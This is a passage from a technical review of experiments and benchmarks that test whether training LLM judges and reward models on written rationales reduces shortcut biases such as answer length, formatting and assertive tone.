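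Another of their experiments suggests that the first term is valuable. They shuffled the detailed rationales so that each accompanied the wrong pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of its comparisons with a model trained on correctly matched rationales. Just and colleagues attribute this to a large η₁. However, shuffling leaves the same rationales in the dataset, and because the label has only two values, it can raise H(R|Z) by at most one bit per rationale. Shuffling does destroy the connection between each rationale and its answers, which is the information in the first term.

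Just and colleagues also have a theorem that deals with bias more directly. It reduces a rationale to the answer it supports and measures how much this reveals about the label. Suppose a model gives an answer a 10% chance of being preferred when the true chance is 30%. A rationale that always supports the preferred answer then carries 0.88 bits of information, compared with 0.47 bits if the true chance were 10%. They conclude that rationales are most useful where predictions from the answers alone are overconfident. But such a rationale is just a copy of the label, which the training data already contain.

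### Two sets of reasons for the same 100 pairs

Whether reasons discourage a shortcut depends on which reasons are given. For example, if the preferred answer is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, a model trained on the labels alone can compare only lengths and give the longer answer an 80% chance of winning. Its loss averages 0.50 per pair, or 50 in total. If Just and colleagues' rationale term is added with a weight of 1, the model must also predict the rationale when told which answer won.

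Suppose 90 of the rationales name a specific factual error in the losing answer, and each losing answer makes eight claims. A model that only compares lengths can at best guess which of the eight claims is false, so its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, per rationale and 187 in total. A model that checks the claims can avoid most of that loss. Training therefore strongly encourages the model to learn to recognise errors, which it can also do when scoring answers. But the rationales have to be specific. If all 90 were just "the other answer contains a factual error", a model could write that sentence every time without reading either answer and be right in 90 of the 100 pairs.

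Suppose instead that 80 rationales say "more thorough", in exactly the cases where the longer answer won, and the other 20 say "more concise". Given which answer won, a model can predict every rationale by comparing lengths, which can bring the total loss on the rationales to zero. Without using length, it can do no better than assign each phrase its overall frequency, for a total loss of 50. The rationale term therefore gives the model a second incentive to detect length and no incentive to check the content.

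A judge like Con-J, which writes its reason before choosing a winner, would do no better. With probability 0.8, it could write that the longer answer is more thorough and then choose that answer. Its average loss for the reason and verdict together would be 0.50, the same as for a length-only model trained on labels.

### The condition both arguments need

The arguments work only if the reasons carry information about quality that the shortcut does not. Ye and colleagues originally assumed something like this when they claimed that the bias affects reasons less. Just and colleagues' theorem has no term for this additional information.

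Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a way to measure it. They study models that learn from both the correct output and the reasoning that leads to it. For two rules that a model might learn, they define

information = −log P(the two rules give the same reasoning and the same output)

A higher value means that fewer examples are needed to tell the rules apart. Here is the comparison between a rule that judges by content and is always right, and one that always picks the longer answer:

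| Training data from the 100 pairs | Share of pairs where the length rule fits | Information per pair | Pairs needed to cut its chance of still fitting to 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 80% | 0.22 | 21 |
| Labels and 90 specific errors | at most 10% | at least 2.30 | at most 2 |
| Labels and "thorough" or "concise" | 80% | 0.22 | 21 |

Specific reasons would be even more useful if the longer answer won all 100 times. The labels would then perfectly fit the rule that longer answers are better, so adding similar pairs could not reveal the problem, but reasons identifying specific errors in two pairs still could.

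Rationales for preferences don't fit this theory exactly. In Altabaa and colleagues' model, each rule produces a single chain of reasoning for each input, and the training data include the correct rule's chain. A preference can have several valid explanations, and the person or model writing one often starts from the label.

Their guarantee also depends on the wrong rule that is hardest to distinguish from the correct one. A judge following one such rule correctly identifies the false claim but still picks the longer answer. It gives the right reason in every pair and the right verdict in 80 of them, so the rule's information value is 0.22, no higher than with labels alone. Informative reasons can therefore correct a length bias only if the judge's verdict depends on them.

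## Experiments that plant a bias in the training data

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows how much of the link between length and preference is a shortcut. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves, tying a surface feature to the label in the training data. They train one model on labels alone and another on labels with explanations, then test both on data where the link is missing or reversed. A model that relies on the feature loses accuracy on this test data, and the experimenters know that the feature should have no influence.

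### A precedent in text classification

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on four tasks with two possible labels each. The tasks were to classify whether a factual claim is true (the CREAK dataset), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC). All four datasets include human-written explanations. For example, CREAK pairs the claim that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells with the explanation that the bell is famous for having a large crack in its side.

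Ludan and colleagues planted each cue by selecting examples. For length, they kept 500 offensive posts that were longer than the median and 500 harmless posts that were not. Every label was still correct, but length now predicted the label perfectly. The other cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups that an algorithm had sorted the texts into.

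One version of the model learned to give only the label. The other learned to write an explanation before the label, and also did so at test time. The test set had 500 ordinary examples per task. For each kind of training, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the largest GPT-3 model lost when the training data contained a planted cue.

| Task | Average of four cues, labels only | Average of four cues, with explanations | Length cue, labels only | Length cue, with explanations |
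|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible sentence (ComVE) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| True claim (CREAK) | 15.1 | 6.0 | 23.8 | 4.8 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 20.3 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| Offensive post (SBIC) | 11.2 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 21.4 |

Explanations reduced the average loss on every task, but they worked less well against length than against the other cues. Across the four tasks, they removed about 60% of the loss from all cues together and about 43% of the loss from length. On offensive posts, the length cue brought accuracy down to 50.4% without explanations and 53.4% with them, when guessing would give 50%. The gain may be small partly because explanations for harmless posts can simply restate the label. Ludan and colleagues show the model writing "this post does not imply anything offensive", which a model could write about any short post without reading it.

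Differences of a few points mean little in these results, because with 500 test examples each accuracy has a sampling error of up to about four points either way. Repeated runs may also differ. For e-SNLI with the present-tense cue and no explanations, Ludan and colleagues report 76.0% accuracy in their main results and 85.8% in a later experiment.

### What the explanations contributed

Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by giving each training example the explanation of another example with the same label. The Liberty Bell claim, for instance, would come with a reason why some unrelated claim is true. They tried this on CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues. On average, shuffled explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points over labels alone, and matched ones raised it by 10.25 points. With the length cue on CREAK, accuracy was 60.4% for labels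 alone, 67.6% with shuffled explanations and 80.2% with matched ones.

So a little over a quarter of the benefit did not require explanations that were about the example. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text distracts the model from the cue. The extra text may also dilute the training signal. Most of the words the model has to predict belong to the explanation, so the label, and any shortcut that predicts it, has a smaller share of each update. An experiment that compares explanations only with bare labels can't separate the effect of the added text from the effect of what the explanations say.

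Ordinary accuracy would not have shown that the shuffled explanations were useless. When there was no planted cue, they gave slightly higher accuracy than the matched explanations, with 86.2% versus 85.0% on CREAK and 90.0% versus 89.2% on e-SNLI.

Explanations written by a language model also raised accuracy, though by less than human ones. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given ten human explanations and wrote the rest, using the correct label for each example. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 points on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 points for human explanations. This is encouraging for reward models because language models write many of the rationales that developers use.

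But nobody would give a sentence's length as a reason that its claim is true, so the explanations in these tasks left out the planted cue without anyone having to remove it. In preference judgments, the cue can enter the explanation, because "more thorough" is a natural reason to prefer one answer over another and may mean only that the answer is longer.

### When explanations made little difference

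On e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues also varied the correlation between the cluster cue and the label. Training with explanations did better than training on labels alone only when the correlation was above about 0.8. In a set with equal numbers of each label and each cue value, a correlation of 0.8 means the cue and the label agree in 90% of examples. If the longer answer wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the corresponding correlation is only 0.4.

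That threshold comes from training sets of 1,000 examples, and it may be lower for larger ones. On ComVE and SBIC, with length or present tense as a perfect cue, labels alone gave accuracy 1.0 point higher on average than explanations at 1,000 examples. At 4,000 examples, explanations were 8.4 points ahead, because the model trained on labels alone had come to rely more on the cue. Developers typically train reward models on far more than 4,000 comparisons.

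Larger models benefited more from explanations. With a planted cue, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.85 points in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and by 1.78 points in the smallest version, which has 2.7 billion. For small models, the drop in accuracy caused by a cue can be a misleading measure of resistance to it. On ComVE, the smallest model's average drop shrank from 29.9 points to 1.3 with explanations, but this was because training on explanations had already reduced its accuracy without any cue from 79.2% to 52.4%, which is close to guessing. With the cues planted, its accuracy was close to guessing both without explanations (49.4%) and with them (51.2%).

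Because GPT-3 also wrote explanations at test time, none of these results isolates the effect of learning from explanations. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) does isolate it, but with small image classifiers, and the explanations are highlighted parts of a picture instead of written reasons. In one task, a classifier had to distinguish drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads. The planted shortcut was a small square in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats. The highlighted region covered a distinctive part of the head and left out the square.

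Training alternated between predicting the label and making the features extracted from the whole picture resemble those from the highlighted region. At test time the classifier received only the picture. On pictures without the square, it was more accurate than classifiers trained on labels alone, so an explanation used only in training can weaken a shortcut. The analogy to length bias is distant, though, because Tao and Shokri could cut the square out of the picture, while length is a property of the whole answer. The way the explanation is used in training also matters. In their tests, an older method that adds a loss term for relying on the wrong part of the picture rarely did better than labels alone.

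### Planting a bias in preference pairs

Ye and colleagues ran a more direct test with Con-J, their generative judge that learns from its own good and bad judgments. When they left out the judgments in which the model argued for an answer it had been told to favor, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 72.4% to 61.3% on text creation.

For the planted-bias experiment, they began with a commercial dataset of about 50,000 comparisons, mostly of answers to middle and high school mathematics problems. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so the content alone was enough to pick the winner in every pair. GPT-4o then altered a share γ of the training pairs in one of two ways:

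| Planted bias | Better answer in training | Worse answer in training | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | restated in simple, accessible language | restated in precise mathematical language | better answer formal, worse answer simple |
| Verbosity | restatement added at the end | unchanged | restatement added to the worse answer |

The experiment used three models trained from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They were a scalar reward model, Con-J, and a version of Con-J that gives only the number of the better answer, both in training and at test time. Each model then judged unaltered test pairs and pairs with the bias reversed.

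The verbosity bias involves formatting as well as length. Ye and colleagues describe the added text as a rephrasing with no new information, but they instructed GPT-4o to write a summary that lists the key points in a numbered format. A model could therefore learn to prefer answers that end in a numbered list without learning to prefer longer answers in general.

A γ of 0.33 is also a stronger bias than it sounds. The planted feature appears in a third of the training pairs and always marks the better answer, so the model sees no counterexamples. In a natural skew, by contrast, the longer answer might win 70 comparisons and lose 30. The threshold of 0.8 that Ludan and colleagues found comes from data with counterexamples, so it can't be compared directly with a value of γ.

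### What the reasons changed

On the reversed pairs, the judge without reasons did significantly worse than Con-J once γ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for verbosity. On unaltered pairs, the two were comparable. Con-J also did better than the scalar model after training on biased data. Ye and colleagues show most of these results only as curves on a graph, but they print figures for the most extreme verbosity condition, in which every preferred answer in the training data had a restatement at its end (γ = 1). The figures are accuracies on unaltered test pairs, split by which answer is longer:

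| Judge | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter or equally long | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0% | 58.7% | 9.2 points |
| Con-J without reasons | 83.0% | 47.1% | 35.9 points |

This is the experiment's clearest evidence about length itself, because no test answer here had a planted restatement. The judge without reasons had learned to favor longer answers in general, and did slightly worse than chance when the better answer was not longer. Both judges compared the same pairs, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups can't by itself explain why one judge's gap is almost four times the other's.

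However, the reasons reduced the bias without improving overall accuracy. Con-J scored 11.6 points higher than the judge without reasons on pairs where the better answer was not longer, but 15.1 points lower on pairs where it was longer. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of pair, Con-J would score 63.3% and the judge without reasons 65.1%. The judge without reasons would be more accurate whenever the better answer was longer in more than about 43% of pairs.

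The reasons also did not stop Con-J from learning the shortcut. At γ = 1, all the models were right on more than 99% of the biased training pairs, but Con-J was right on only 59% to 68% of unaltered pairs. That is far below the 85.0% it reached on mathematics after training on ordinary data. It is close to the 63.4% that the untrained model scored on the ordinary mathematics test, although the filtering means that the test pairs are not quite the same. When every training pair contains the shortcut, Con-J seems to learn little about mathematics that it can use once the shortcut is gone. With the format bias, however, it was noticeably better than its starting model on unaltered pairs when γ was 0.67 or lower.

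### Reasons or the generative form

Con-J's advantage over the scalar model could come from its reasons or from its generative form, and the version without reasons helps to separate the two. On ordinary data, with no planted bias, the results were as follows:

| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Generative judge without reasons | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
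| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Con-J leads by three points on text creation, but the judge without reasons leads by at least as much, so the lead must come from the generative form or from the way Ye and colleagues train generative judges. Writing reasons did not significantly improve ordinary accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers often already contain step-by-step reasoning for the judge to follow. Con-J's advantage on reversed pairs therefore does not seem to come from reasons making it a better judge in general, and it appears only when there is a shortcut to resist.

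The comparison with the scalar model is less informative, because the two models were also trained differently. The scalar model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 128 examples per update, while Con-J was trained with direct preference optimisation, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 24 examples per update. The scalar model's learning rate was 18 times higher, which could by itself have moved it further from its pretrained judgment and closer to the planted pattern. In their preprint, Ye and colleagues list the higher rate for both models, which leaves some doubt about the settings.

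The two generative judges are the better comparison because they share a starting model and a training method. But comparing them still doesn't isolate the effect of learning from reasons, because only Con-J writes reasons at test time. A judge that has just written "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" can use that sentence when it gives its verdict, and this alone might protect it from the shortcut. Soumik's results count somewhat against this explanation, since asking untrained judges for a step-by-step analysis did not reduce their preference for padded answers and sometimes increased it. However, those judges weren't checking mathematics. Training a judge on reasons and then asking it for only a verdict would show whether the training itself protects it.

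The quality of the rationales may matter too. In a small additional test, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade Con-J's training rationales, then trained two judges on 3,181 samples each. The judge trained on rationales with full marks for correctness and for consistency with the verdict reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the judge trained on lower-rated rationales. The two groups contained different mathematics problems, so better rationales may not be the only cause of the difference. The test also had no planted bias, so it can't show whether better rationales give more protection against one.

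### Why mathematics favors the reasons

The experiment covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one subject. That subject suits explanations unusually well because every wrong answer contains an error that can be identified, such as an incorrect step or result. There may be no such error when two people disagree about which of two poems is better.

Another advantage is that the rationales came from the pretrained Qwen model, which saw the altered answers but had not learned that the planted feature went with winning. It was not especially likely to praise a numbered restatement, though it may have favored detail in general. The planted bias was therefore in the training pairs but largely absent from the model that wrote the rationales. This setup comes close to building in the assumption in Con-J's theory that bias affects reasons less than verdicts.

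An annotator who chooses an answer because it is longer will probably describe it as more complete, so unlike the planted bias, the annotator's bias enters both the label and the reason. In the mathematics data, every preferred answer was correct, and the planted feature only gave the model an easier way to identify it. The experiment shows that reasons can help a model use content when content and a shortcut both lead to the right label. It does not test what happens when annotators have picked the wrong answer because of the shortcut.

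The rewriting could also have made some labels wrong. For the format bias, GPT-4o restated wrong answers without being told that they were wrong, and it may have corrected some of them. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o fixed typing errors it hadn't been asked to fix. If it corrected wrong answers here, some reversed test pairs would contain two correct answers, which would lower every model's accuracy and make the differences between models harder to interpret.

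### A test with human reasons and a confident tone

Neither Ludan and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested people's reasons for preferring one answer to another, open-ended requests, or a planted confident tone. An experiment could cover all three by asking annotators to choose between two answers to each request for advice or explanation and write down why. A language model would then make one answer in each pair sound more confident and the other more hesitant. The preferred answer would be the confident one in 80% of the training pairs and the hesitant one in the other 20%, so that tone usually, but not always, predicts the label, as length does in real data. The model would have to keep hedges on uncertain claims, because they are part of a good answer.

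The experimenters would need two sets of reasons for the same labels. The original annotators wrote the first set before the answers were rewritten, so they could not have mentioned the planted tone. A new group would write the second set after seeing the rewritten answers and learning which one had won. Some of them would probably say that the winner was clearer or more authoritative. Since the answers and labels would be identical, any difference between judges trained on the two sets must come from the reasons.

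Two more judges would serve as controls, one trained on labels alone and one on shuffled reasons. All four should give verdicts both with and without writing reasons first. The main measure would be the difference between each judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is confident and on pairs where it is hesitant. With 1,000 test pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two judges' accuracies on one kind is about two percentage points. Training each judge several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

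If the reasons written before the rewriting narrow the gap and those written afterwards widen it, reasons can correct or reinforce a bias, depending on their content. If both sets narrow it only as much as shuffled reasons do, the benefit comes from the extra text rather than the explanations.

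## Tests of released judges and reward models

Researchers can test the many released reward models and generative judges for bias without training any themselves. The biases in these models come from real training data, so such tests are more realistic than experiments with a planted bias. But released models differ in many ways besides whether they learned from explanations, so it is hard to say why one is less biased than another.

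### How JudgeBiasBench works

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 generative judges and 7 scalar reward models on their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases, including length, formatting (which they call "beauty") and assertiveness. Their example of assertiveness is the wrong answer "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

For each bias, they drew 500 comparisons from HelpSteer3, the human preference dataset that Lai and colleagues also used. Except in the length test, they left out comparisons in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. For length, formatting and assertiveness, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, weakening or removing the feature in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. In the length test, it shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse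 one. Each judge saw both the original pair and the rewritten pair.

Rewriting an answer can change which of the two is better. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and rewriting the worse answer to look more attractive turned it into a useful guide to productive argument. To filter such cases out of the benchmark, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those where it agreed with the original human label. This left 291 pairs for length, 304 for formatting and 351 for assertiveness.

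Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the original order of quality still held in 97. All 16 of the length pairs they checked passed, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If 15% of the length pairs were faulty, a sample of 16 would still contain no faulty pair about 7% of the time. Of the 16 formatting pairs they checked, two failed.

The filter may also favor some judges over others. It removes the pairs that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and similar pairs would probably fool other large language models too. Prompted language models may therefore look less biased on this benchmark than they are.

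The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = pairs judged correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before the rewrite

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs. After the rewrite, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong, so its rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 pairs it originally got wrong don't count, because the added feature can't have caused those mistakes.

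A judge that guessed at random would have a rate of about 50% without being biased, so the rate is a poor measure of bias for judges with low accuracy. JudgeLM-7B, for example, has a length rate of 59.1%, but it was right on only 53.0% of the original length pairs. There is also no removal test, so a judge that dislikes long answers would look unbiased.

### Judges that write feedback

These are the bias sensitivity rates of ten of the judges, where lower is better:

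| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted language model | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | prompted language model | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted language model | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | prompted language model | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted language model | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
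| Selene-1-Mini | fine-tuned generative judge | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | fine-tuned generative judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Auto-J (13B) | fine-tuned generative judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | scalar reward model | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | scalar reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |

Learning to write feedback as well as a verdict did not reliably protect Auto-J and Prometheus 2 from length bias. Auto-J reversed almost three quarters of its correct verdicts once length favored the worse answer, and Prometheus 2 reversed about half. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which output only a score, reversed 12.5% and 15.5%.

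Some reversals come from inconsistency rather than bias, because any rewrite can change a close decision. Inconsistency changes verdicts in both directions, while a bias toward the added feature mostly turns right verdicts into wrong ones. Across all the biases in its test, Auto-J changed 1,149 verdicts from right to wrong and only 201 from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 44.5%, below chance. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. Many of its reversals therefore seem to come from inconsistency, and the gap in bias between the two models is even larger than their reversal rates suggest.

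One possible explanation for the feedback-writing judges' poor results is that they gave their reasons after the verdict, too late to affect it. Zhou and colleagues don't print their prompts. But Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) ran Auto-J and a larger version of Prometheus 2 with the judges' own prompt formats in *OffsetBias*, and both give reasons first in the printed outputs.

In one of those outputs, the user asked for a quick story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The short answer uses both words, while the long one, about a captain who finds treasure and fights a dragon, uses neither. Auto-J chose the long story, writing that it "effectively uses the given words". Prometheus 2 wrote that both stories contain the required words, praised the long one as more detailed and chose it. Writing reasons first did not help because both judges wrongly stated that the long story used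 the required words.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strong reasoning ability makes generative judges less biased, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Their results for length do not support this well. Those three models have length rates of 11.2%, 22.5% and 30.5%, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't cite for reasoning, has a rate of 13.0%. Overall ability may explain the low rates just as well as reasoning does. All four models are far larger than the fine-tuned judges in the table, and newer models have since replaced these four.

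### Six models built on Llama 3.1 8B

A fairer comparison uses models built on the same language model. Selene-1-Mini, a generative judge, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, as are five of the scalar reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The right-hand column of this table gives each model's average rate over the nine biases tested in both kinds of model, weighted by the number of pairs.

| Model | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Average of nine biases |
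|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1-Mini (generative) | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Base-RM-RB2 | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 23.3% |

Selene ranks third of the six on length. It was right on about 220 of the original length pairs, so the margin of error on its rate is almost six points either way. It is clearly less sensitive to length than Instruct-RM-RB2 and probably more sensitive than Skywork-Reward-V2, but chance could explain its differences from the other three.

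The result for assertiveness is much clearer. Selene's rate of 43.8% is twice that of the worst scalar model, a gap far too large to be chance. Selene also has the highest rate for formatting, though Skywork-Reward v0.2 is only about a point lower. Selene's training did not make it generally resistant to surface features, whatever its effect on length.

Over the nine biases that Zhou and colleagues measured in both generative judges and scalar models, Selene's average rate is 27.6%, higher than that of any of the five scalar models. Its published overall rate is 23.9%, well within the scalar models' range, but that figure also includes three biases that don't apply to models that score each answer separately. These three concern which answer comes first, a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a phrase such as "wait, wait, wait" inserted between the two answers. Selene's rates on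 them were only 15.1% to 18.6%, which lowers its overall rate.

The same correction lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 10.2% to 8.5%, because it did worse on the three extra biases than on most of the others. Each of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models averages 11.4%. The best generative judge in the test is therefore slightly less biased than the best scalar models, although Claude is a general-purpose language model rather than a dedicated judge.

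### What else differs between the models

Models that share a base model can still differ in other ways, of which training data is probably the most important. The five scalar models on Llama 3.1 8B all produce only a score, without written reasons, yet their length rates range from 15.5% to 38.2%. The way developers collect and clean their data can therefore change length bias by more than 20 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates of Skywork-Reward-V2 to its larger and more carefully filtered preference data.

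Park and colleagues point out that most preferred answers in other judges' training sets came from GPT-4, which tends to write long answers. A judge trained on such data can learn to favor length along with quality.

Age is another confound. Auto-J and Prometheus 2 date from 2024 or earlier, while Skywork-Reward-V2 dates from 2025, and language models got much better at this kind of task during those years. On a length test by Park and colleagues, two models that had not been trained as judges performed very differently: the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model chose the better answer in 0% of trials, and its Llama 3 successor did so in 61.8%.

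Size may matter more for generative judges than for scalar models. When Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds with added debiasing data, the generative judges' bias sensitivity fell noticeably as model size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, while that of the scalar models hardly changed. Comparing the two at 8 billion parameters may therefore put generative judges at a disadvantage that would shrink with larger models.

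Another comparison on a shared base, Qwen3-8B, is also confounded. The language model itself, prompted as a judge, has a length rate of 41.2%, while the Skywork scalar model built on it has a rate of 12.5%. The scalar model learned from a large set of preferences and the prompted judge had no such training, so the gap shows how much good preference data can achieve, but not whether explanations help.

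### An earlier benchmark with a similar ranking

Park and colleagues had already found that generative judges did worse than scalar models on EvalBiasBench. The researchers selected, edited or wrote its 80 comparisons by hand, and in each, the worse answer has a feature that tends to mislead judges. Seventeen test for length bias. Each judge evaluated every comparison with the answers in both orders, for 34 trials on length and 160 in total. Random guessing would score 50%.

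| Model | Kind | Accuracy on length | Accuracy on all biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | generative, writes reasons | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| Auto-J | generative, writes reasons | 11.8% | 37.5% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | generative, writes reasons | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Starling-RM-34B | scalar | 11.8% | 53.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | scalar | 41.2% | 60.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | scalar | 41.2% | 71.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 47.1% | 75.0% |
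| Park and colleagues' baseline judge | generative, verdict only | 76.5% | 66.3% |

Unlike JudgeBiasBench, EvalBiasBench has no unaltered version of each pair, so a wrong verdict could come from bias or from failing to recognise the better answer. But a judge that simply could not tell which answer was better would score around 50%. The three judges that write reasons scored between 0% and 18% on length, so they systematically chose the longer, worse answer.

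Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after its verdict doesn't seem to matter much. PandaLM gives its verdict first, while Auto-J and Prometheus 2 give their reasons first, and all three did very badly. With only 17 length comparisons, the small differences between them mean little.

Park and colleagues speculate that scalar models do better because their training directly compares two answers and widens the gap between their scores. Generative judges are instead trained to predict text.

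Their own baseline judge is a counterexample, at least for length. They trained this generative judge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 270,000 ratings and comparisons, before adding any debiasing data. Its instructions for comparing answers forbid it to explain its choice, yet it scored 76.5% on length, far above all four scalar models and the 23.5% scored by the language model it started from. So a generative judge can learn to resist the longer answer without writing reasons when it gives its verdict. Its instructions also require an answer to contain no more and no less than the user asked for, which may have helped.

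This result weakens the claim that the generative form causes length bias, but it doesn't show that explanations reduce it. The judges that write reasons did worst, and the one told to give only a verdict did best. The judges were all trained on different data, which more likely explains the gap than whether they write reasons.

### Generative and scalar models trained on similar data

Zhou and colleagues compared two models whose training data differ much less. They trained a generative judge and a scalar reward model from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using preference pairs from the same collection. The generative judge first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts in the right format. The scalar model learned only from the labels. Neither version described here received debiasing data.

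| Measure | Generative judge with reasoning | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias sensitivity rate | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 73.1% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| RewardBench | 80.4% | 89.9% |
| RM-Bench | 61.8% | 69.8% |

This time the judge that writes reasons is less biased. The averages again cover different numbers of biases, twelve for this judge and nine for the other model, but that can't account for the whole gap. Even if the judge had made no errors on the three extra biases, its average on the other nine would be about 31%, still below the other model's 33.3%.

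The comparison is good evidence that a generative judge with reasoning can be less biased than a scalar model trained on similar data. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the difference, because the two models also differ in their training method, in their learning rate (the scalar model's was five times higher) and in whether they write anything before the verdict. The generative judge also learned from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The untrained language model already had a bias rate of 26.9%, so the training that used GPT-4o's reasoning lowered bias by about six points. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate results for length in this experiment.

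Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of training on reasoning. They trained four generative judges that differed only in the first stage of training, which used roughly 1,200 examples. One learned to give only a verdict, and the other three learned to imitate reasoning written by different language models. All four then had the same reinforcement learning, which included debiasing data.

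| First stage of training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 14.3% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.1% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning by GPT-4o | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the first stage consistently reduces bias. The reduction ranges from 3.5 points with GPT-4o's reasoning to 0.2 points with Gemini's, and 0.2 points is too small to count as an effect.

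Accuracy on the rewritten pairs also casts doubt on this interpretation. The judge that began with bare verdicts was right on 76.6% of them, slightly more often than two of the three judges that began with reasoning. That judge and the one taught by DeepSeek-R1 were equally accurate on the original pairs. After the rewriting, the judge that began with bare verdicts turned more right verdicts into wrong ones (about 10.4% of all pairs, compared with 8.8%), but also more wrong verdicts into right ones (about 14.1%, compared with 12.3%). This looks more like inconsistency than a stronger bias toward surface features. Only the judge that began with GPT-4o's reasoning had both a clearly lower rate and higher accuracy on the rewritten pairs, and its gain in accuracy was less than one point.

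The first stage may also have affected how much the judges wrote at test time. Zhou and colleagues say the judge trained on bare verdicts behaved more like a direct classifier. If that judge wrote less reasoning before its verdicts, the comparison mixes the effect of learning from reasons with the effect of writing them.

### Generalising to long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Long-form RewardBench* that scalar models generalise better than generative ones trained on the same data. This conclusion is about the length of the training texts, so it does not show that scalar models have less bias toward longer answers.

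Huang and colleagues made 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained scalar and generative models on each group. They then tested the models on long answers. The scalar models were about equally accurate whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer texts. A model whose accuracy doesn't depend on the length of its training texts could still strongly prefer the longer of two answers. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their generative models wrote reasons, so the experiment can't show what effect writing reasons had.

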